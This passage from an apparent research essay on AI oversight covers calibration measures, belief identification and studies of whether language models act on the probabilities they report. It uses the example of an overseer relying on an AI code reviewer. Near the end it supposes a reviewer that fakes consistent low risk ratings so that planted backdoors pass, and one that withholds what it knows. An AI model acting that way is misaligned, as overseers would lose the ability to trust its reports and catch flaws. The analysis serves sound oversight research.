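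But, as before, no finite sample is enough to estimate the CDL if ratings never repeat. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows why, using a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts are spread between 1/3 and 2/3 and never repeat. Because each forecast occurs only once, someone with hindsight could replace it with the outcome that followed. Compared with those replacements, the forecaster's CDL appears to be at least 1/9, however long the record.

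They suggest that decision makers round the reports before acting on them. Their measure, the soft-binned calibration decision loss, uses a rounding grid chosen so that the rounding error and the remaining calibration error are about equal. Someone who acts on the rounded reports can lose at most four times this measure by trusting them, for any bounded loss function. The bound requires only that she round the reports, which is in her control, and it holds for any kind of error the reviewer makes. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes another measure, rankECE, also meant to be possible to estimate and useful for decisions.

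The 2025 work by Gopalan and colleagues on efficient calibration covers every bounded loss and instead limits the corrections, comparing the reviewer only with those from a chosen family. If the corrections must keep the ratings in the same order, the best one for the reversed ratings is to rate every change 0.10. At a cost ratio of 19, the overseer would then block everything and save 1,300 of a possible 1,600 units. A somewhat larger family, which can still be checked with a finite sample, also includes corrections that reverse the order, so it would reveal the full 1,600.

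In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) defend the restriction to order-preserving corrections as common sense, because nobody would carry an umbrella only when the forecast chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. This argument is good if the ratings are at least roughly in the right order. In simulations by Bairaktari and colleagues, the largest interval error, which the order-preserving approach relies on, closely tracked one decision maker's avoidable losses. When they replaced every prediction p with 1 − p, the correlation disappeared, although the measure still gave a valid upper bound.

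### Two weaker guarantees

Kleinberg and colleagues propose a less demanding measure, U-calibration. The U-calibration error is the most that anyone with a bounded loss could gain by ignoring the reviewer's reports and acting on the event's overall rate instead. The reversed ratings fail this test, because at a cost ratio of 19, acting on them loses 1,300 units more than acting on a constant rating of 0.10.

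A reviewer can have zero U-calibration error and still give ratings that lead an overseer to avoidable losses. Suppose it gives 900 sound changes a 0.05 probability of being flawed and gives 100 flawed changes 0.50. Both ratings are closer to the truth than 0.10 is, so no decision maker does worse with them than with a constant 0.10, and the U-calibration error is zero. An overseer who thinks a missed flaw is 24 times as bad as a false alarm blocks any change rated above 0.04. She therefore blocks all 1,000 changes and loses 900 units, one for each sound change. She could have lost nothing by blocking only the changes rated 0.50.

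In exchange, U-calibration is easy to achieve. A forecaster who makes T predictions in sequence can reduce the average U-calibration error at a rate of 1/√T, even if an adversary chose the outcomes beforehand. Knowing the loss in advance would not improve this rate. Hu and Wu achieve almost the same rate for the CDL, but no method can reduce the expected calibration error that quickly in the worst case.

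Smooth calibration starts from what is easy to measure. It gives each report p a weight w(p) between −1 and 1, and the weights of two reports can't differ by more than the reports themselves do. With y equal to 1 for a flaw and 0 otherwise, the smooth calibration error is

max over w of E[w(p)(y − p)].

Gopalan and Hu explain that this makes the measure robust, because a small average change in the predictions changes the measure by at most twice that amount. For the reversed ratings, the two weights can differ by at most 0.16. The errors are +0.16 in one half and −0.16 in the other, so the smooth calibration error is ½ × 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.0128. The expected calibration error is 0.16, more than 12 times as large.

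The error is so low because a few small shifts would make the reviewer calibrated. If 80 of the flawed changes rated 0.02 were rated 0.18 instead, and 80 of the sound ones rated 0.18 were rated 0.02, both ratings would be calibrated. The average shift over all 1,000 changes would be 0.0256. But the overseer can't make these corrections, since she doesn't know which changes are flawed.

*Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) gives a more extreme example. It rains on half the days, and a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 50.01% on every dry day and 49.99% on every rainy day. The smooth calibration error is about 0.01%, yet someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% is wrong every day.

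Their remedy is to add random noise to the forecasts before acting on them. If the forecasts are an average distance ε from calibrated ones, the noise reduces the CDL to the order of √ε. No method that adjusts each forecast separately can guarantee a better rate. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) extends the remedy so that it also protects against adjustments of the noisy forecasts.

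For the reversed ratings, the noise would be around √0.0128, or 0.113. If the overseer adds a random number between −0.113 and 0.113 to each rating, she blocks about 37% of the changes rated 0.02 and still blocks all those rated 0.18. Her expected loss falls from 2,200 units to about 1,720, which is still almost twice what she would lose by blocking everything.

The table shows how many times more data an overseer needs to halve the sampling error for each of several measures, using rates from Bairaktari and colleagues.

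| Measure | What a low value guarantees | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| CDL | Little avoidable loss from trusting the exact reports | No amount is enough |
| Expected calibration error of rounded reports | Little avoidable loss after rounding | 8 times as much |
| Square root of smooth calibration error | Little avoidable loss after adding noise | 16 times as much |
| Largest interval error | Little to gain from order-preserving corrections | 4 times as much |
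| Soft-binned CDL | Little avoidable loss after rounding | Slightly over 4 times as much |

In theory, the soft-binned CDL has the best combination of properties, and no measure that protects every bounded loss can do better than a factor of four. In tests with 1,000 cases, the soft-binned CDL's estimates varied less than those of the rounded expected calibration error in all four settings.

### Rare disasters

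Even with a guarantee for every bounded loss, the overseer must still name one number, the worst loss she could suffer. Hu and Wu scale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, so the actual loss from miscalibration grows in proportion to the stakes. If one disaster is as bad as 10,000 false alarms, a CDL of 0.01 allows an avoidable loss of up to 100 false alarms per change.

Very low probabilities are also hard to check. If each deployed change independently causes a disaster with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n changes is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n changes without a disaster, the overseer can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/n. To certify a rate below one in 10,000, she needs about 30,000 changes without a disaster.

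Even a good reviewer will often fail that test. If the true rate is exactly one in 10,000, she should expect three disasters in 30,000 changes. The true rate has to be about 58 times lower than the rate she wants to certify for her to have a 95% chance of seeing none.

This is a burden whichever requirement she chooses. If she wants calibrated beliefs and the reviewer uses ten different ratings for its safest changes, certifying each rating separately takes about 300,000 changes. Calibrated decisions take only 30,000, because she can pool all the changes she deploys and certify their average rate.

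But she can't avoid the test by asking only about losses. Suppose she deploys 1,000 changes and none causes a disaster, so she records no loss. The true disaster rate could still be three in 1,000, which would mean an expected loss of 30 units per change. Blocking a sound change loses only one unit, so she can't tell from her record whether to deploy or block.

A code reviewer as busy as OpenAI's may review enough changes, but learning their outcomes is harder. If audits find only one backdoor in ten, the overseer needs ten times as many changes to certify the same rate. The sample must also resemble future changes, which is doubtful if whoever plants the backdoors can choose when.

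An overseer can reduce the number of trials by planting backdoors herself. Suppose she has good evidence that at most one change in 100 contains a backdoor. The reviewer can then miss one backdoor in 100 and still let through at most one per 10,000 changes. Catching all of 300 planted backdoors would certify that miss rate, but only if they are as hard to find as real ones.

### When a short list is enough

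Many overseers don't need protection from every possible loss. An overseer choosing between two or three actions could list the losses that matter to her and ignore the rest. Rossellini and colleagues make a similar point about doctors, who rarely need to distinguish a 73% risk from a 74% risk but must know whether a patient's risk is above a threshold, such as 80%, that calls for immediate attention.

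For a yes-or-no event and two actions, this reply is convincing. Only the ratio of the two losses affects the decision, and the overseer can name a range of ratios without knowing the exact losses. If she is sure that a missed flaw is between 5 and 50 times as bad as a false alarm, her threshold is between about 0.02 and 0.17. She needs the average rating to be right both above and below every threshold in that range. The reversed ratings would fail this test, even if she did not know that the ratio would turn out to be 19.

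A list of exact losses is more fragile when the overseer has a third action, because a change in one loss can move two thresholds. If she can again send changes to an engineer for inspection at half the loss of a false alarm, and a missed flaw is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, she should do so when the probability of a flaw is between about 0.026 and 0.5. If the engineer's time becomes more expensive and the loss from an inspection rises to 0.8 of a false alarm, the range shrinks to between about 0.042 and 0.2.

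Checking every interval of ratings deals with this problem. Bairaktari and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Aaron Roth and Mirah Shi that limits how much a decision maker could gain by consistently replacing some of her actions with others. For any bounded loss, the gain is at most a constant times the number of actions times the largest interval error. This covers replacements that reverse her decisions, such as deploying whatever she would have blocked. An overseer with three actions therefore gets a useful guarantee without specifying any losses, but the bound is weak with hundreds of actions.

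The reply is less convincing when the reviewer has to distinguish several outcomes. For yes-or-no events, Kleinberg and colleagues show that every bounded loss is essentially a weighted mixture of losses with a single threshold. The worst U-calibration error over all bounded losses is therefore at most twice the worst over single-threshold losses. With four or more outcomes, no family of basic losses described by finitely many parameters can generate all bounded losses in this way. Even if the probabilities are well calibrated for each outcome separately, some decision makers can lose heavily by trusting them. An overseer who must tell sound changes from accidental flaws, planted backdoors and licence violations can still list her own losses. But passing her tests is little evidence of how well the reviewer will serve someone with different losses.

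An overseer who uses a short list also assumes that the losses are the same for every change. If a flaw in the login system is far worse than one in a help page, the overseer has to check each kind of change separately, with less data for each.

Finally, she has to be able to put an upper limit on the harm from a missed flaw. If one backdoor could be 100,000 times as bad as a false alarm, her range of thresholds extends down to about one in 100,000. Certifying a rate that low takes about 300,000 changes without a failure, even though she has only two actions and knows exactly how bad each error would be.

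## Do models act on the probabilities they report?

So far the reviewer has mostly supplied numbers and the overseer has made the decisions. If the reviewer blocks and deploys changes itself, good reports protect the overseer only if the reviewer acts on them. She can watch its choices, but each one depends on how likely it thinks a flaw is and how bad it thinks a missed flaw would be, and she can't see either.

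### One choice, many beliefs

Suppose the reviewer blocks a change. It might assign a 10% chance to a flaw and weight a missed flaw 19 times as heavily as a false alarm, or it might assign a 68% chance and weight the two errors equally. Either way, deploying has about 2.1 times the expected loss of blocking, so the decision to block is consistent with both probabilities.

Offering the reviewer more actions doesn't help. An action's expected loss is a sum over the possible outcomes, and each term is a probability multiplied by a loss. If we replace the probabilities μ with any other nonzero probabilities μ̃, and multiply every loss under outcome s by μ(s)/μ̃(s), then no term changes:

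μ̃(s) × [μ(s)/μ̃(s)] × ℓ(a, s) = μ(s) × ℓ(a, s).

A reviewer with the new beliefs and losses would make the same choice as one with the old beliefs and losses, whatever actions were available. Economists call this the identification problem.

Savage proved in 1954 that if a person's preferences among bets obey certain axioms, she acts as if she were maximising expected utility with some set of probabilities. The axioms guarantee that such a description of her exists, but not that it is the true one. The probabilities are unique only if each prize is worth the same to her whatever happens, an assumption that *The shape of incomplete preferences* calls "ultimately arbitrary and untestable".

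Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 that the probabilities we infer from someone's choices depend on which prize we assume is worth the same to them in every case. In a simplified version of their example, a dollar will buy either 100 or 200 yen tomorrow, and a trader is indifferent between winning a dollar in the first case and winning a dollar in the second. If a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases, she must think them equally likely. But because of what a dollar buys in each case, she is also indifferent between winning 100 yen in the first and 200 yen in the second. If a yen is worth the same to her in both cases, she must think the first twice as likely as the second.

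*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) adapts an example from letters between Savage and the economist Robert Aumann. A paralysed man may recover within a year. His wife is indifferent between buying and not buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he doesn't. If money is worth the same to her either way, she puts his chance of recovery at 90%. If money is worth twice as much to her when he is well, the same indifference implies a chance of about 82%, so her choice alone doesn't reveal her belief. Savage replied to Aumann that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it".

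An overseer has an advantage over Savage, because she can tell the reviewer what the costs are. She can't be sure that it accepts them. Suppose she says that a missed flaw is r times as bad as a false alarm, and the reviewer privately multiplies this by k. It blocks a change when

r × k × p/(1 − p) > 1.

By varying r, she can find k × p/(1 − p) for each change, but she can't separate k from the odds. If k is the same for every change, she still learns which changes the reviewer considers riskier and by what factor their odds differ, but not the odds themselves, which she would need to check calibration. If k varies because the reviewer cares more about some systems than others, she can't trust the ranking either.

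Tsakas proposes asking about something else, a proxy that is related to the outcome but doesn't matter to the person in itself. In the code-review case, suppose that half of all changes, chosen at random, go through a clean-up that removes some flaws and leaves no visible trace. The overseer has the reviewer bet on whether a change went through the clean-up, first supposing that the change is flawed and then supposing that it is sound. The cost of a flaw is the same on both sides of each bet, so it drops out. If the reviewer's answers are 25% and 55%, its probability q of a flaw must satisfy

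0.25q + 0.55(1 − q) = 0.50,

which gives q = 1/6. This method still makes an assumption about the reviewer's preferences, namely that it doesn't care about the clean-up itself. That is easier to defend than assuming that it weighs flaws exactly as instructed.

### Competence instead of known preferences

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can work out how an agent's environment behaves from the agent's choices alone. The proof assumes that, for each goal made up of a sequence of sub-goals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

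The procedure resembles a series of bets. Suppose an agent can repeat an action 100 times, and an observer wants to know the probability that the action fails. She gives the agent a goal it can meet with either at most k failures or more than k. Its first move commits it to one of these options, and a competent agent picks the more likely one. As she raises k from 0 to 100, the agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k". If it switches when k is about 10, the failure probability is about 0.10. How bad different errors would be doesn't affect the choice, because the agent either achieves the goal or doesn't.

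If n is the largest number of sub-goals the agent can handle and P is the true probability of a transition, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With n = 201 and δ = 0.1, the estimate of a probability of 0.10 is accurate to within about 0.03. For a probability of 0.001, the margin is about 0.003, more than three times the probability itself. An agent can therefore be highly competent without learning how often rare events happen, and rare events may be what an overseer most wants to know about.

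The result does not hold for agents that look only one step ahead. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that does as well as possible on every goal about the next state, whatever the environment's probabilities are, so those probabilities can't be inferred from its choices. A reviewer that makes one decision about each change is closer to this agent than to the long-range planner. The overseer can learn more by varying the costs, but to interpret the reviewer's choices she again has to assume that it accepts those costs.

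Richens and colleagues also have a different aim from Savage, whose method can attribute beliefs even to an agent that acts at random. They recover how the environment actually behaves, which the agent must have learned in order to exploit it so well. The same procedure recovers the agent's own model of the world if they define competence relative to that model, but they then have to assume that the agent has a model and acts almost consistently with it.

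In a small test, the theorem's assumption that agents are competent at every goal proved stronger than necessary. The test used agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, and every agent failed completely on some goals. The average error in the recovered model still fell at about the predicted rate, 1/√n, as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random. Its theorem for random behaviour requires the agent to achieve more than half the best possible chance of success.

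An overseer can't assume a reviewer is competent when she doubts that it is trying to do what she asks. If the reviewer reliably blocks ordinary flaws but lets certain backdoors through, its choices about those backdoors don't meet the theorem's condition. The theorem also shows only that an agent's choices contain a model of the world, not that the agent consults that model or that its reports match it.

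### Sixteen answers from one number

Smolin and Wilder test whether a single number for each case, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, can predict the model's answers to many different questions about that case. They use 500 cases in each of three domains. The uncertain fact is whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, or whether one version of a social-science survey gets a higher average response than another.

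Nine models answered 16 prompts about each case. Three prompts asked how likely the event was, as a number, on a five-point scale and as a choice among five ranges. One asked for a plain yes-or-no decision. The other 12 described the four ratios from the earlier example, which compare the harm of a missed event with that of a false alarm, in three ways each. For instance, a 10% threshold for screening a patient can be given directly, as a statement that missing the disease is nine times as bad as an unnecessary test, or as a bet that wins nine points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not.

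In their statistical model, z is the belief about a case, and the log-odds of a "yes" to decision prompt j are

αⱼ + βⱼ × ln(z / (1 − z)), with βⱼ above zero.

They fitted α and β for each prompt on some of the cases. For the remaining cases, they estimated z from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then estimated z from the decisions and predicted the probability answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time and explained 60% to 90% of the variance. Less capable models were much harder to predict. Allowing two hidden numbers per case, or a more flexible link between belief and answer, made almost no difference.

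For the best models, the stated probability alone gave more than 90% of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other answers together. An overseer of a capable model may therefore learn little more about its decisions from a long series of bets than from asking it for a probability.

But good predictions don't show that a model acts on the same number it reports. Suppose a reviewer says 0.05 whenever it acts as if the probability were 0.10. The statistical model can account for a constant difference like this by adjusting α, and still predict the reviewer's decisions perfectly. The thresholds at which models switch decisions are better evidence. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models that Smolin and Wilder compared in detail, switched close to the instructed thresholds. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to take the equivalent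 action when the decision was described another way. In a stricter test, Smolin and Wilder fitted the statistical model to decisions under two of the three descriptions, then used the instructed thresholds to predict decisions under the third. For the best models, the statistical model still explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variance.

The identification problem limits even this evidence. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) explains that fixing a person's utilities reveals her beliefs, and fixing her beliefs reveals her relative utilities. Smolin and Wilder treat the stated probabilities as the model's beliefs, so a model whose threshold is too high may be misreporting its beliefs or weighing the costs differently from how they were stated. If the threshold is right, the simplest explanation is that the model believes what it reports and accepts the stated costs,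 although errors in both could cancel out.

A model can also hold several beliefs about the same case. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason five separate times about each of 30 cases per domain, then drew five probability reports from each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the reports on a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Reports also predicted decisions better when both followed the same reasoning. An overseer who asks for a probability in a new conversation may therefore get a different belief from the one behind the action.

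### Changing a model's confidence from inside

Reports and choices could go together without either depending on confidence. A difficult question, for instance, might lead a model both to state a low probability and to avoid answering. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions about facts, in four phases:

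1. A model answers 1,000 questions and can't abstain. The researchers measure its confidence from the probability it gives to its chosen option, adjusted using 1,000 other questions.
2. The model sees the same questions with an added option to abstain.
3. The researchers change the model's internal activations and see whether it abstains more or less often.
4. They tell the model to abstain if its confidence is below a stated threshold, which they vary from 0 to 100%.

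In the second phase, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence in the first phase, when it couldn't abstain, predicted which questions it would abstain on. The effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, its subject matter or how easily the researchers could find relevant text. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%.

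The third phase used Gemma 3 27B, whose activations the researchers could edit. They calculated the average difference in activations between 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak. Adding this difference while the model worked on 500 other questions lowered its abstention rate from 28.2% to as low as 7.0%, and subtracting it raised the rate to as high as 66.5%.

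Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence between abstaining and answering, and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, but they defined the edit partly by the model's confidence in the abstention option. The edit may therefore have changed the model's inclination to abstain as well as its uncertainty about the facts.

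A model can use its confidence to make decisions even when that confidence is inaccurate. Gemma 3 27B had higher confidence in a correct answer than in an incorrect one only about 62% of the time. The models also didn't apply the instructed thresholds exactly. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it should have answered under any threshold below 80%, but it was as likely to abstain as to answer when the threshold was 46%. Gemma rarely abstained with the original instructions, and the researchers tried 20 rewordings to find one that worked.

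The results of Kumaran and colleagues also count against the idea that a single belief lies behind every answer. Each model separately rated its confidence in words, from "no chance" to "almost certain". These ratings were worse than the first measure at identifying correct answers, but for all four models, adding them to the first measure improved predictions of when the model would abstain. Smolin and Wilder, by contrast, needed only one number. The difference may arise because Kumaran and colleagues tested older models, or because they mostly required an immediate answer, while Smolin and Wilder asked for reasoning first.

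### Beliefs that change with the stakes

Calibration and decision calibration both assume that the prediction for each case stays the same whatever losses the overseer applies to it. That assumption fails if the reviewer raises its estimated probability of a flaw whenever the overseer says that flaws cause large losses.

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) separates this failure from a failure to act on the stated probability. It uses ten cases from each of 20 datasets, on subjects such as loans, medicine and equipment failure. In one case, a university must decide whether to offer support to a student who may drop out. An unnecessary offer costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so the university should offer support if the chance of dropping out is above 9.1%.

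The researchers first asked each model for the probability five times without mentioning costs, and averaged the answers. In a new conversation, they added the costs and asked for both a probability and a decision. They used five pairs of costs and eight ways of describing them, including insurance, trading and bets. If the two probabilities differ by more than random variation would explain, adding the costs changed the model's belief. A decision that doesn't follow from the second probability is a separate error.

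Researchers tested six small open models with 2 billion to 12 billion parameters. When the models answered without reasoning, changing the stakes shifted the probabilities they reported by 0.16 to 0.24, after allowing for random variation. A shift of 0.16 would raise the probability reported for a code change from 0.02 to 0.18, enough for an overseer that blocks at 0.05 to reject it. Between a quarter and a half of the decisions also contradicted the probability stated in the same response, and larger models did hardly any better. Reasoning reduced these contradictions to between 5% and 8% of decisions for the three more capable models, but the other three still contradicted themselves in 15% to 50%.

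Yamin and colleagues then trained each model to repeat its original probability and choose the action that followed from it. They didn't use the true outcomes, so the training could make a model consistent without making it accurate. For example, it wouldn't correct a reviewer that always reported 0.10 and acted accordingly.

Training reduced both errors but didn't remove them. For models trained to answer directly, the shift in belief fell to between 0.02 and 0.12. Models trained to reason first did best on decisions, and the three more capable ones contradicted themselves in fewer than 2% of cases when the costs came in a familiar form. On new subjects, models trained to answer directly applied the costs about as well as on familiar ones, but their beliefs shifted two to three times as much. When the costs were described in unfamiliar ways, these models' beliefs stayed almost as stable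 as with familiar descriptions, but they contradicted themselves in 16% to 43% of decisions. Three of the models trained to reason first did worse on unfamiliar descriptions than they had when reasoning before training.

The researchers also tested what models do when someone doesn't specify a loss. A threshold can't be calculated from one loss alone, so a coherent model should report its probability and decline to decide. Without training or reasoning, the models correctly identified which losses were missing, if any, in only 11% to 43% of cases. After training, the figure was at least 85% for every model that answered directly. If an overseer hasn't decided what losses to assign, a reviewer that prompts her for them is safer than one that assumes values without disclosing them.

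### When the belief comes from activations

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's actions with beliefs decoded from its activations instead of with its reports. The open model gpt-oss-20b had to navigate a small grid, collecting a key to open a door on the way to a goal. It saw the whole grid at every step. The researchers used probes to decode its beliefs about its position, the key and the door, and a second method to infer from its moves how much it valued each state.

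The researchers used both estimates to calculate how much value the model lost by not choosing the best action under its decoded belief. Across 3,194 decisions, this belief-action gap fell from 0.467 when they forced the model to act immediately to 0.268 after it had reasoned. The decoded beliefs became less precise after reasoning. On states not seen in training, the probes identified the exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterward. More precise beliefs about the grid therefore don't seem to explain the improvement in actions.

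The size of the gap is uncertain because the estimate of what the model valued was poor. The estimated values correctly predicted its moves on new states 29.2% of the time before reasoning and 45.2% afterward, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. Because of the identification problem, some of what looks like a failure to act on beliefs could instead come from mismeasured preferences.

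Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which the model correctly reported a wall in one direction but moved that way anyway. They also tracked its preferred move as it reasoned and asked it about the grid at many points. Its preferred move changed 682 times, and only 14 of those changes came with a report about the current state switching from wrong to right or the reverse, so the model could revise its plan without revising what it said about the world.

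The model's written reasoning strongly influenced its action. When the researchers gave the model reasoning from a different decision, it put a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 on the move that went with that reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 on the move it had originally made. When they edited its activations by adding a direction associated with a particular move, the model made that move in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than after a random edit. Kumaran and colleagues were much more successful at changing how often a model abstained, but whether to answer is a simpler choice to influence than which move to make.

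### What an overseer can infer

The evidence that coherence rises with capability comes mainly from Smolin and Wilder, who compared nine models on the same tasks. Yamin and colleagues found the same pattern when models reasoned before deciding, but coherence hardly improved with size when they answered directly. Okcu and colleagues studied only one model, so their results concern the effect of reasoning rather than capability. It is now reasonable to expect that a capable model that reasons will draw largely on the same information for its reports and its choices. There is less reason to expect this of a small model that has to answer at once. A company might use such a model to review thousands of changes cheaply.

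All four experiments used simple tasks, with a yes-or-no event, a question with four answers or a grid with four moves. Most of the models were small or old. More importantly, none of them had anything to gain by misleading the researchers. Agreement between a model's reports and its choices is good evidence against an accidental mismatch, but a model could also fake a belief consistently. For example, a reviewer that wanted a coding agent's backdoors to get through could report a risk of 0.02 for the code containing them and deploy it at every risk threshold above that.

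If the reviewer's reports and choices do share one belief, an overseer who checks its ratings against past flaws to test for calibrated beliefs also learns something the theory doesn't guarantee, which is how the reviewer would act on its own, even at cost ratios she has never tried. Likewise, an overseer who requires calibrated decisions can infer a range for each probability from the reviewer's choices at different cost ratios and check those ranges against outcomes, without asking for a number.

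If an AI reviewer's reports and actions don't reflect the same belief, the overseer needs to test whichever one she relies on. When she makes the decisions herself, calibrated reports are enough, even if the reviewer would have acted differently. When the reviewer decides, she should test its actions, with the costs described as they will be in use. If she uses outcome indistinguishability, she can include the stated costs in the description of each case and test the ratings separately at each cost level. If the same 1,000 changes get an average rating of 0.10 when she mentions no costs and 0.26 when she says that flaws are expensive, at least one set of ratings must fail the test, because the number of flawed changes is the same.

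## What each requirement reveals about hidden knowledge

An overseer can notice when a reviewer's choices don't match its reports. Information the reviewer never reports is harder to notice, because the reports can look perfectly good without it. One example is enough to show which requirements would reveal that information.

### One rating for every change

Suppose the reviewer rates all 1,000 code changes 0.10, and the overseer sees only these ratings. The reviewer's activations, however, separate the changes into two groups. One group has 200 changes, of which 90 are flawed (45%), and the other has 800, of which 10 are flawed (1.25%).

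Like the constant reviewer in the first example, this reviewer is both calibrated and decision calibrated. If a missed flaw is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the overseer blocks every change and loses 900 units, as she expects. If she had deployed every change, she would have lost 1,900, so she has no reason from her records to think she could do better.

If she could see the two groups, she would block the 200 risky changes and deploy the other 800. She would have 110 false alarms and 10 missed flaws, for a loss of 110 + 190 = 300 units. Two-thirds of her actual loss therefore occurs because the reviewer didn't report information it had.

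If the two errors are equally bad, the same information doesn't help her. Both flaw rates are below her threshold of 0.5, so she deploys everything and loses 100 units with or without it. The split changes her decisions only if her threshold is between 0.0125 and 0.45, that is, if she considers a missed flaw about 1.2 to 79 times as bad as a false alarm.

Some hidden knowledge makes no difference to the decisions at hand. But this overseer had named the 19-to-1 loss in advance, and the reviewer still passed the test for it without revealing what it knew. Naming the right loss didn't help expose that knowledge, because decision calibration considers only decision rules that use the rating, and every change has the same rating.

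### Coarser forecasts stay calibrated

Pooling groups in this way never spoils calibration. If the rating in each group equals its flaw rate, the weighted average of the ratings equals the flaw rate of the combined group:

0.2 × 0.45 + 0.8 × 0.0125 = 0.10.

Pooling never lowers the expected loss. Let L(p) be the lowest expected loss when the probability of a flaw is p. At a ratio of 19, this is the smaller of 19p (deploy) and 1 − p (block), so L(0.45) = 0.55 and L(0.0125) = 0.2375. The weighted average for the separate groups is 0.30 per change, while the loss for the pooled group is L(0.10) = 0.90. For any loss function, L is the lowest of several straight lines, so its graph never bends upwards and its value at an average is never below the average of its values. The two are equal when the same action is best for all the pooled groups, as it is here when the errors are equally bad.

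DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, turned this into a way of ranking calibrated forecasters. Forecaster A is at least as refined as forecaster B if someone who hears only A's predictions could imitate B's by relabelling them, perhaps with some added randomness. Let νA(x) be the share of cases to which A gives probability x, and let h(y | x) be the chance that the imitator announces y after hearing x. The requirement is that, for every y,

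Σₓ h(y | x) νA(x) = νB(y) and Σₓ h(y | x) x νA(x) = y νB(y).

The left-hand equation makes the imitator announce each number as often as B does, and the right-hand one keeps her calibrated. To imitate the pooled reviewer, she replaces both 0.45 and 0.0125 with 0.10. She can't reverse this replacement, because someone who hears only 0.10 doesn't know which ratings to raise. The most refined forecaster says 0 or 1 every time and is always right. The least refined always announces the overall rate, which DeGroot and Fienberg call "well-calibrated but clearly useless".

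The idea comes from work on what makes one observation more useful than another. Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) calls experiment A more informative than experiment B if, whatever the losses, a decision maker who sees A can achieve any level of risk she could achieve with B. Blackwell proved that this holds whenever someone can simulate B from A by adding randomness. This is because anyone who sees A can generate an artificial B and then follow any rule designed for B, as the QuantEcon lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains.

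The converse is harder to prove. If A is at least as good as B for every decision, then B must be a noisy or coarser version of A. Blackwell proved this in 1951 for facts with only two possible values, which covers a change that is either flawed or sound. Others proved it for experiments with a finite number of outcomes before Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, dealt with the general case.

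An overseer choosing between two calibrated reviewers should therefore take the more refined one, whatever she plans to do with its ratings. But such a strong conclusion leaves many pairs unranked, as *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion* (DeGroot, 1987) points out. One such pair is the reviewer from the first example, which reports 0.02, 0.24 and 0.60, and a reviewer that reports the hidden split. In the table, the log score is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the reviewer gave to what happened. Lower numbers are better in every column.

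| Reviewer | Loss if a missed flaw costs 1 | Loss if a missed flaw costs 19 | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports 0.02, 0.24 or 0.60 | 80 | 420 | 0.058 | 0.201 |
| Reports 0.0125 or 0.45 | 100 | 300 | 0.059 | 0.191 |
| Always reports 0.10 | 100 | 900 | 0.090 | 0.325 |

Both informative reviewers are more refined than the constant one, but neither is more refined than the other. The three-number reviewer is better when the errors are equally bad, and the two-number reviewer is better when a missed flaw is 19 times as bad. Even the two most familiar scores rank them differently. DeGroot and Fienberg prove that every strictly proper score, meaning one that a forecaster can maximise only by stating her true probability, splits into a calibration part and a refinement part. Such a score always matches the refinement ordering where that ordering applies, but elsewhere the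 ranking depends on which score the overseer uses.

In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart conclude that a calibration score can't identify expertise, because a forecaster can always make the score as small as she likes. They recommend the Brier score instead, because it also measures refinement, and they give a procedure that makes any series of forecasts calibrated without losing refinement. This suggests a division of labour in which the overseer corrects miscalibrated ratings, using her records of past flaws, and the reviewer preserves distinctions, because the overseer can't restore them once they are removed.

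### A poor score doesn't show that anything is missing

The overseer still can't tell from the Brier score whether the reviewer has held something back. A score of 0.090 is the best possible if nothing distinguishes the flawed changes from the sound ones. Gopalan and Hu similarly point out that, in general, a large squared error may mean either that the outcomes are random or that they follow a pattern too complex for the predictor.

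To find the difference, the overseer has to divide the changes that share a rating. *Beyond calibration* (2022) uses the name "grouping loss" for the spread of true probabilities among cases with the same score. Any division gives a lower bound on it, since more variation may remain inside each region. In the code-review example the two groups give

0.2 × 0.35² + 0.8 × 0.0875² ≈ 0.031,

which is the difference between the Brier scores of 0.090 and 0.059.

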